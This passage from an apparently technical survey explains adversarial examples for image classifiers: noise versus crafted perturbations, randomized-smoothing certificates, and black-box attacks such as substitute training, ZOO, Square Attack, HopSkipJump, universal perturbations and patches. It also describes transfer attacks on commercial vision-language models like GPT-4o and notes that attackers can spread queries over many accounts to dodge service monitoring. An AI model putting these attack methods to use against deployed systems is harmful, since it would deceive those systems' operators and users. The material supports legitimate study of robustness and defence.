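Noise of length 2.8 is about twice as long as the 1.36 perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack needed on MNIST for the easiest target. Yet even much stronger noise lowers accuracy only slightly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary MNIST network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 96.9% at σ = 0.3, where the noise has a length of 8.4 before clipping.

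A linear score w·x + b shows why. Noise changes the score by

σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ)

The terms are independent and have mean zero, so their variances add. The total has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. An attacker who knows w can choose a perturbation as long as the noise, about σ√n, in the direction of w. This shifts the score by σ√n‖w‖, which is √n times the standard deviation from noise, or 28 times for an MNIST image.

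Suppose every weight is 0.02 or −0.02, so ‖w‖ is 0.02 × 28 = 0.56. Noise with σ = 0.1 then typically shifts the score by about 0.056. The FGSM perturbation moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, for a total shift of 784 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 1.57. If the score starts at −0.5, the FGSM perturbation flips the prediction, while noise would need a draw almost nine standard deviations from the mean. FGSM succeeds because its small changes all raise the score, whereas about half of the changes from noise lower it and nearly cancel out the rest.

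#### From linear scores to deep networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, who also created DeepFool, extended this result to deep networks in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). They draw a line through the image in a random direction and measure the distance, either way along it, to the first point where the prediction changes. They prove that this distance is about √n times the distance to the nearest boundary. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 388.

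The proof requires the boundary between each pair of nearby classes to be almost flat. Its bounds for any single direction are also wide, because a random line may run nearly parallel to the boundary. With a confidence parameter of 0.05, the bounds for linear classifiers are about 0.3√n and 33√n.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied semi-random noise, in which the attacker receives a random set of m directions and may combine them in the most harmful way. The required perturbation length is then about √(n/m) times the shortest distance. With 1% of the directions, the factor is only 10, regardless of image size. An attacker who can combine even a small fraction of the directions therefore does far better than random noise.

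Experiments on four networks, with 1,000 images each, fitted this formula well. For m between n/4 and n/100, the average distance was at most 10% above the prediction. The smallest m tested was n/100, so the experiments don't directly test pure noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives similar results for Gaussian and uniform noise and finds that they accurately predict the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

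### Do errors under noise explain adversarial examples?

Ford and colleagues argue that errors under noise and nearby adversarial examples are two signs of the same weakness. They consider the error set, which contains every input that the network misclassifies. A noise test estimates how much of the surrounding noise falls into this set, while an adversarial attack looks for its nearest point. If the boundary of the error set is flat, one quantity determines the other:

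distance to the nearest error = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here μ is the share of noisy copies that the network misclassifies. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies lie about 5.5 from the original, more than twenty times as far, and the network classifies 99% of them correctly.

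To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the σ that gave a 1% error rate for each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. They conclude that strangely shaped boundaries aren't needed to explain adversarial examples, because networks that make some errors under noise should have errors this close.

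In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error of another class at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The rate of one kind of error under noise is thus a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

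#### An argument without flat boundaries

Ford and colleagues' other argument holds for any network. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far random points can typically lie from a set of a given probability. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance to an error equals this bound when the boundary is flat and is smaller for any other shape. For the median distance to reach 0.5 at σ = 0.1, the error rate can be at most Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million.

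This theorem is about noisy images, while attacks normally start from clean ones, and applying it to clean images still depends on the boundary being roughly flat. The inequality also sets only an upper limit on the distance from noisy images to errors. A network needs a very low error rate under noise to keep that distance large, but a low rate isn't enough, because a thin region of errors could pass close to an image and contain almost none of the noisy samples.

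#### Exceptions

The same paper reports a clear exception in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. This network resists L∞ perturbations much better than an ordinary one, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to threshold the pixels, which makes its response far from linear. Small perturbations then have little effect, but larger random changes can push pixels across the threshold.

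Results for other kinds of image damage are mixed too. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy under speckle noise from 62.8% to 81.8%, and training on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 raised it to 91.1%. But on images with severely reduced contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%, and training on Gaussian noise lowered it to 19.4%.

The evidence supports a close link between Gaussian noise and small L2 perturbations on ordinary networks, but not that a network that resists one kind of change will generally resist others. The geometry also doesn't explain why the network makes errors under noise.

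### Noise and current vision models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 recent models that answer questions about pictures, including models from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families, on 49 kinds of image change. Even severe noise often had little effect, while changes to the geometry or resolution lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. On the MMBench questions, flipping a picture vertically lowered accuracy more on average than the strongest Gaussian noise tested.

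*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that severe noise lowered a LLaVA model's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 61.9% to 57.4%. The accuracy of a version trained to remove noise from its internal image features fell from 63.5% to 60.4%.

Noise can do much more harm to a model that controls a robot from camera images. *StableVLA* (2026) reports the following success rates on three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

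| Gaussian noise | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| Severity 3 | 71.4% | 96.6% | 59.2% |
| Severity 4 | 50.6% | 93.0% | 28.8% |
| Severity 5 | 9.4% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Performance drops most on long tasks, perhaps because they give the robot more chances to make a mistake. On the spatial tasks, severity 3 makes almost no difference but severity 5 makes the model nearly useless, so testing only one level can be misleading.

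The file format of noisy images can affect a network's accuracy as much as the noise does. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it under severe Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files that people can hardly tell apart from the uncompressed ones.

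### Attack, corruption or control

Software developers classify Gaussian noise in different ways. Torchattacks lists it among its attacks, and CleverHans describes its uniform-noise version as "a weak attack". Baidu's code labels Gaussian noise a metric. Saxena and colleagues treat it as a corruption, meaning damage that occurs without an attacker, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

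A single draw of Gaussian noise is better called a "corruption", because nobody chose it for its effect on the network. Though inefficient, drawing noise repeatedly until the network makes a mistake is an attack, because the attacker uses the network's predictions to select the perturbation. The perturbed input is an adversarial example as long as a person can still classify it correctly.

Noise is most useful as a control in tests of other attacks, because it separates the effect of a perturbation's direction from the effect of its size. In Banerjee and Saifuddin's tests, noise within the attack's budget had almost no effect, so nearly all the damage from PGD came from its direction. The FastJSMA experiments use random pixels for the same purpose. A fair control has the same size as the attack's perturbation after clipping, measured in the same norm. If the attack is allowed to check many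 candidates against the network, the control should get the same number of random draws.

Noise can also expose weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that only mask gradients, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. CleverHans suggests random search as another check for masked gradients. Testing accuracy under noise can wrongly flag a sound defence. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network would fail this test, although it does resist small L∞ perturbations.

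### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also be part of a defence. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of it and returns the class that f predicts most often. A perturbation that is small compared with the noise only slightly changes how often f predicts each class.

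Let pA be the probability that f predicts the most common class for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g keeps its prediction under every perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No attack within that distance can change the prediction. This guarantee is called a certificate, and R is the certified radius.

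#### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Adding a perturbation δ to the image moves the centre of the noise by δ. The attacker wants f to assign less than half of the noisy images to A.

Among all classifiers that assign a share pA of the noise around the original image to A, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation δ. This boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the image to keep that share on A's side. If δ is shorter than this distance, the centre of the noise stays on A's side and A still wins the vote. Since this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any f with the same pA. A larger radius cannot be guaranteed without more information about f.

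Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same distance, 1.16, when 1% of noisy copies cause errors at σ = 0.5. The nearest error of the original network f should lie at this distance if the boundary is flat, while g's prediction can't change within it. The network f may still have adversarial examples much closer to the image, but they are too rare among the noisy copies to change the vote.

#### Estimating the radius

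Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies with f and take the most common class as A.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often f predicts A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), which follows from setting pB to 1 − pA. Otherwise, give no answer.

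Certifying an ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The number of copies also limits the certified radius R. Even if f gives the same answer for all 100,000, the lower bound on pA is only 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ.

An attacker may still be able to make the system useless without causing a wrong answer. If a perturbation brings the top two classes close to a tie, the prediction procedure often returns no answer.

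The original network must classify noisy images well, so developers train it on them, but noise still lowers its accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15 and measured 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. More noise permits a larger radius but destroys more of the detail that the original network uses to classify images.

### Certified accuracy today

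Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The best published figures have risen considerably since 2019, partly because of denoised smoothing. This method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The table compares Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results with those *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports for a 2023 version of the method. Each figure uses the best single noise level for that radius.

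| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% |

(Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0, but 100,000 copies can certify at most about 1.9 at that noise level. The 19% probably comes from a network with stronger noise.)

The newer system is also much larger. Its denoiser has 552 million parameters and its classifier has 305 million, while the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues used has about 25 million.

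No single σ is best at every radius. With denoised smoothing on ImageNet, σ = 0.5 gives a certified accuracy of 52.4% at a radius of 1.0 but 0% at 2.0. Raising σ to 1.0 gives 24.0% at 2.0, but accuracy without any perturbation drops from 74.4% to 56.0%. Sun and colleagues therefore train another network to choose σ for each image. Because a perturbation could change that choice, they smooth and certify this network as well, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

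Their system achieves 60.6% at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beats an earlier method with variable noise at 0.5 and 1.0 but not at 2.0, where that method reaches 25.2%. Denoised smoothing with a fixed σ of 0.5 is slightly to moderately better at every tested radius up to 1.5. The advantage of variable noise is that one system covers both small and large radii.

Adversarial training can also help. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies PixelDP, an earlier form of smoothing, to vision transformers. Training against both L2 attacks and noise raised certified accuracy on three small-image datasets. On one of them, using both from the start made the network ignore the image, so training had to begin with noise alone.

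#### What an L2 certificate covers

A certified radius of 1.16 covers changing one feature from 0 to 1, which has an L2 length of 1, but not a full JSMA round, which makes two such changes and can have a length of 1.41. The radii are small compared with the perturbations from attacks that change every pixel. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 1/255 gives an L2 length of 1.5, and the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 allows a length of 12.2.

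Gaussian noise naturally gives certificates in L2, but other noise distributions can certify regions of other shapes, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses Laplace and uniform noise for L1. With uniform noise, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table, and almost ten times faster certification. The method saves computation by treating the network as linear near each image. Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't need this approximation, so the 81.0% may be a weaker guarantee than the figures from sampling.

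## Attacks without access to the network's gradients

An attacker who wants to fool an online service usually can't see its weights, and so can't run JSMA, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack on it directly. An attacker with no access to the target can attack a similar network and hope that the result fools the target too. If the target returns a score for every class, the attacker can estimate gradients or, like the one-pixel attack and Sparse-RS, try random changes and keep the useful ones. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still query it to find where the label changes.

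### Attacking a copy of the network

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they fool other networks too. An attacker with a similar network can therefore run any white-box attack on it and send the result to the target without querying the target first.

Training a similar network normally takes a large labelled dataset. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided this by using the target to label their data. Their attack trains a local copy, the substitute, as follows:

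1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each image.
3. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
4. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and sends the altered images to the target.

Step 4 decides which queries the attacker makes next. Random noise images didn't work, because substitutes trained on them learned nothing useful. The new images come from this formula instead:

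x_new = x + λ × sign(∇ₓF_c(x))

Here c is the label the target gave x, F_c is the substitute's output for that class, and λ is usually 0.1. The gradient is one row of the substitute's Jacobian, so the paper calls the method Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

The augmentation step is not an attack, though its name can cause confusion with JSMA. It changes every pixel slightly, without computing a saliency map or targeting a wrong class. The attacker uses JSMA or FGSM only afterwards, on the finished substitute. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) distinguishes the two stages, but *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) loosely describes the substitute as based on the Jacobian saliency map.

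A positive λ moves the new image further into the region that the substitute assigns to the image's class. Papernot and colleagues found that periodically reversing the sign of λ helps. After nine rounds, one substitute agreed with its target on 89% of test digits instead of 78%. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range. Another likely reason is that negative steps move images towards the boundary between classes, where the attacker learns more from each label.

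The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images lead to 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can double the set for the first three rounds and then create new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round. Ten rounds then take 3,600 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses this technique, called reservoir sampling.

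### Tests on hosted classifiers

Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST digits to three commercial services, which trained classifiers without revealing how. They then attacked these classifiers with digits altered by FGSM, using the gradients of a substitute network and an L∞ budget of ε = 0.3. The network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits when the substitute's training had started from 150 MNIST test images. It misclassified 78.72% when the training had started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, although that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly.

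The attacks on Amazon and Google used two kinds of substitute, a neural network and logistic regression, which is a much simpler linear model. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
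| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These queries are needed only to train the substitute, which can then produce any number of adversarial examples. The rates include digits that the services misclassified even without an attack, about 8% of the test set. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, which is easy to fool.

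More accurate networks may be harder to fool with the substitute attack. MetaMind's network had reached only 94.97% accuracy on MNIST. Chen and colleagues ran the attack on an MNIST network of the design that Carlini and Wagner had trained to 99.5%. They gave the substitute the same design as the target and allowed a larger ε of 0.4, but only 40.6% of untargeted attempts and 7.48% of targeted attempts succeeded.

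JSMA examples also transfer between models, but they do so often only when many pixels are changed. On a locally trained MNIST target, changing 7.14% of the pixels (56 of 784) gave an average transfer rate of 14.70% across several substitutes. Changing 28.57% (224 pixels) raised the rate to 55.53%, but this is twice the 112 pixels within which people in the earlier study could still read about nine in ten digits. For these tests, Papernot and colleagues made JSMA keep changing pixels until it reached the set percentage, instead of stopping just after the example crossed the substitute's decision boundary.

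The target doesn't have to be a neural network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that only the substitute must be differentiable. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* describes a study that made JSMA examples on a neural network and used them to attack random forests and decision trees that detect intrusions in industrial control systems. The study didn't address whether the altered records were still valid traffic.

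An attacker can also use a substitute model to bypass masked gradients. In one test, the target had been trained on FGSM images with ε = 0.15. FGSM images at ε = 0.3 fooled it 10.12% of the time when computed from its own gradients and 38.54% of the time when computed from a substitute's. Training the target at ε = 0.3 did defend against attacks of that size, reducing the substitute attack's success rate to 1.31%.

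### Why perturbations transfer

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so two networks whose gradients have the same signs produce the same perturbation. The attack can still work if only some of the signs match. In the linear example from the section on noise, FGSM raised the score by 1.57, and a rise of just over 0.5 would have changed the prediction. If a substitute network gives the right sign for 70% of the pixels and the wrong sign for 30%, the score still rises by (0.7 − 0.3) × 1.57 = 0.63, which is enough to change the prediction.

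Papernot and colleagues compared the gradient signs of a substitute and its target on 10,000 MNIST images. The signs agreed more often than chance in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and the agreement grew as the substitute trained. Substitutes with less agreement also produced examples that transferred less well. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) offers a compatible hypothesis, that networks trained on the same data develop decision boundaries with a similar structure.

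The substitute's design matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. At ε = 0.4, a substitute with the same design as the target reached a transfer rate of 76%, while eight other designs ranged from 43% to 66%. The three lowest rates came from the three substitutes without convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over an image.

Target networks also differ in how vulnerable they are to transferred examples. El Khayati and colleagues used PGD to make adversarial examples on EfficientNet and tested them on four small networks that read Arabic handwriting. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 98% to 85% for MobileNet but from 92% to 4% for MnasNet. They don't state the perturbation budget, and Gaussian noise reduced MobileNet's accuracy to 28%, so these figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

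### Making examples transfer better

A PGD attack with many steps can fit its perturbation too closely to the one network it attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) compares this to training, with the attacked models as the training data and the perturbation as the thing that has to generalise. Three techniques help:

- **Momentum.** The attacker adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones and steps according to the signs of the sum. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign contributes little, while one with a consistent sign keeps moving. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also collects gradients at several points near the current image.
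- **Input variation.** The attacker applies a random transformation to the image before computing each gradient, so the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions.
- **Model ensembles.** The attacker combines the logits of several networks and attacks them all at once. A perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to rely on a quirk of one.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* used all three together against the best defences and the official baselines from a 2017 competition. The average success rate was 73.0%, 6.6 percentage points above the winning attack's.

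### Commercial vision-language models

Recent transfer attacks target commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Most change the features that an openly available image encoder produces, much like the earlier PGD attack on LLaVA. They rely on the commercial model's hidden encoder to react similarly.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested attacks of this kind on GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Direct transfer is less effective on commercial models than on open ones, so every attack in the comparison also used an ensemble and input variation. The paper's own attack outperformed the earlier encoder-based attacks on all three models.

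*SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a March 2025 paper whose title reports over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. This figure isn't directly comparable with a success rate on a classifier, because a model that answers in free text has no single label to change. Researchers have to decide how wrong an answer must be for the attack to count as a success.

### Estimating gradients from scores

If the target returns class probabilities, the attacker doesn't need a substitute. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates the derivative for pixel i from two queries:

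ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 for pixel i and 0 elsewhere, and h is 0.0001. For an untargeted attack, f is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest other class. This margin equals the Carlini–Wagner logit margin, which Chen and colleagues describe as its inspiration. The two are equal because each log-probability is the class's logit minus a term shared by all classes, which cancels in the difference.

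The earlier picture of a cat has probabilities of 0.67 for cat and 0.24 for dog, which gives a margin of 1. Suppose that brightening pixel i by 0.0001 raises the margin to 1.00005 and darkening it by 0.0001 lowers the margin to 0.99995. The estimate is 0.0001/0.0002 = 0.5, so darkening the pixel by 0.1 should reduce the margin by about 0.05. If the service rounds its probabilities to three decimal places, differences this small disappear and the attacker needs a larger step h.

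The same queries could supply the derivatives for JSMA. Each query returns all ten class probabilities, so two queries give their derivatives with respect to one pixel. A full MNIST Jacobian takes 1,568 queries, and the attack needs a new Jacobian in every round.

Large images require far more queries. Estimating one complete gradient for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input features, takes 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore estimates the derivatives for 128 randomly chosen features at a time and changes those features before estimating more. On ImageNet, it also searches for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the whole image, which leaves 3,072 values to optimise.

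Chen and colleagues attacked 150 ImageNet images this way, with up to 1,500 rounds per image. The untargeted attack, which had no fixed limit on L2 distance, succeeded on 88.9% of them with an average distance of 1.20. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all of them with an average distance of 0.37. Chen and colleagues note that 192,000 derivative estimates are fewer than the number of features in the image, but each estimate takes two queries, so the attack makes about 384,000 queries.

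Targeted attacks can take even more queries. One attack ran for 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, before the network first classified a picture of a bagel as a "grand piano". It also required a finer perturbation, of up to 128 by 128 pixels.

### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate altogether. For an L∞ budget ε, their untargeted attack works as follows:

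1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which changes every colour channel by ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each channel, set the change throughout the square to ε or −ε at random.
3. Keep the new square if it lowers the correct class's margin over the strongest other class. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the network makes a mistake or the queries run out.

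Nearly every value in the perturbation stays at the limit of the budget throughout the attack, where successful L∞ perturbations usually end up. On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares have sides of about 50 pixels.

The squares work well against convolutional networks because each filter processes a small square patch. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 patches, while a 3 by 12 strip of the same area contains only 10. Scattered pixels may not fill any. The attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with random pixels.

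The figure of 73 comes from tests on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The attack fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly, and half of the attacks needed no more than 11 queries. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the initial stripes were often enough.

Square Attack needs far fewer queries than ZOO, partly because it is allowed larger perturbations. On Inception-v3, it averaged 197 queries when it could change each value by up to 0.05, which allows an L2 distance of up to 26. ZOO's average distance was 1.20. A version of Square Attack limited to an L2 distance of 5, about four times ZOO's average, failed on 7.1% of images for the same network and averaged 1,100 queries, still a small fraction of the number ZOO needs.

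Square Attack can also compete with white-box methods. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, it reduced accuracy to 88.25% at ε = 0.3, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%, though it had a budget of 50 runs of 20,000 queries per image. Under an L2 budget of 2, where the network's gradients are unreliable for PGD, a single run of Square Attack reduced accuracy to 16.7%, compared with 59.8% for PGD with 100 restarts.

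### Walking along the boundary

An attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether a small change helped, because the label usually stays the same. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) therefore start from an image that the network already misclassifies and bring it closer to the original. The starting image is random noise for an untargeted attack and a real picture of the target class for a targeted one.

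Each round of their Boundary Attack has two steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, at the same distance from the original image.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original. Keep the result if the label is still wrong after that.

The attack adjusts its step length as it goes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much for steps of that length, and the attack shortens them.

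Every intermediate image is misclassified, so a success rate is only informative with a distance limit. A more useful measure is how close the attack gets to the original image for a given number of queries. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the final median L2 distance is about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for DeepFool. The attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

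Boundary Attack also works on defensively distilled networks because it never uses gradients. On MNIST, its median distance was about 1.8 for a distilled network and 1.7 for an ordinary one. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities. These models were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

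### Learning from rejected steps

Boundary Attack discards every step that restores the correct label, although that label shows which side of the boundary the step reached. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, uses these answers to estimate the direction of the boundary:

1. Search between the misclassified image and the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
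2. Add many tiny random perturbations to this point and query the label of each result. Average the perturbations, counting those that give the wrong label as positive and the others as negative.
3. Step in the averaged direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and return to step 1.

Suppose an image has two features and the true direction away from the correct class is (0.8, 0.6). The attacker tries the perturbations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first and third give a wrong label, and the other two give the correct one. The attacker reverses the signs of those two and averages all four to get (0.5, 0.5), which is about 8 degrees from the true direction. Real images have thousands of features, so HopSkipJump starts with 100 perturbations per round and increases the number over time.

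The table gives the median L2 distance for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Queries per image | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

With 1,000 queries, the L∞ version of HopSkipJump found adversarial images within 8/255 of the original in about 70% of untargeted attempts on CIFAR-10. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remain difficult. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance from the original was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted ones.

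Later attacks need even fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two candidate directions by testing both at the same distance, instead of measuring exactly where each one crosses the boundary. It outperformed four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet networks.

Query counts matter because services limit and monitor requests. When Chen, Jordan and Wainwright wrote their paper, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about 33 seconds, while the 1.2 million that Boundary Attack used on one ImageNet picture take about 11 hours. A service could also flag a user who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, although an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

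## Universal perturbations, patches and changes not measured by a norm

Most of the attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each image and keep it small under some norm, but neither is necessary. A single perturbation can fool a network on most images, and so can a plainly visible sticker. Sometimes rotating the image is enough. Text needs a different approach because an attacker can't change a letter by a small amount, such as 8/255, the way they can change a pixel value.

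### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the network's prediction for most images. The attacker computes it once and can then add it to any new image without further gradients or queries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build it from a set of training images:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding δ already changes its label, move on.
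3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation that takes x + δ across the boundary, and add it to δ.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the budget.
5. Keep going through the images until δ changes the labels of a chosen share of them.

Suppose images have two features and the L∞ budget is 0.1. The first image needs δ = (0.08, 0.02) to change its label. The second keeps its label under this δ and needs a further (0.05, 0.03), for a total of (0.13, 0.05). Step 4 clips this to (0.10, 0.05), which may not be enough to change the second image's label. Changes made for later images can also stop δ from working on earlier ones, so the attack usually needs several passes.

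With 10,000 ImageNet training images and an L∞ budget of 10/255, the method changed the predicted labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. The rate was 84.0% for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks. These rates include images that the network had already misclassified, so they don't directly measure the loss of accuracy.

The direction of δ matters far more than its size. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an average change of about five brightness levels changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same L2 length changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this by similarities between the decision boundaries around different images. They found that the smallest perturbations that change each image's label mostly lie close to a small set of shared directions. A random mixture of the 100 main directions, scaled to the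 same length, changed 38% of labels on new images.

Universal perturbations also transfer to other networks. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the five other networks, though one made for GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46%. Training the VGG-F network on universal perturbations made it a little more robust, lowering the success rate of a newly computed one from 93.7% to 76.2%, but a second round of training brought no further improvement.

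*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes another construction, which uses the singular vectors of Jacobian matrices. These are the directions in which a network's internal features change fastest. The method's only similarity to JSMA is that both use the Jacobian.

### Adversarial patches

A universal perturbation covers the whole image, which makes it hard to apply to a real scene. An adversarial patch replaces one small region, and its pixels can take any valid value. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, train a patch to work on any picture, wherever it appears:

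choose p to maximise the average of log F(A(p, x, l, t))ₖ over random x, l and t

Here k is the target class, and A applies a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch p and pastes it onto image x at location l. In each round, the attacker pastes the current patch onto several images at random positions, sizes and angles, then adjusts the patch's colours to raise the average log-probability of the target. A pattern that works only in one corner or at one size raises this average only a little.

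This technique is called expectation over transformation. Brown and colleagues didn't vary the lighting, but *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists brightness and perspective among the transformations that attackers now commonly use. An attacker can account for lighting by brightening or darkening the patch by a random factor before computing each gradient.

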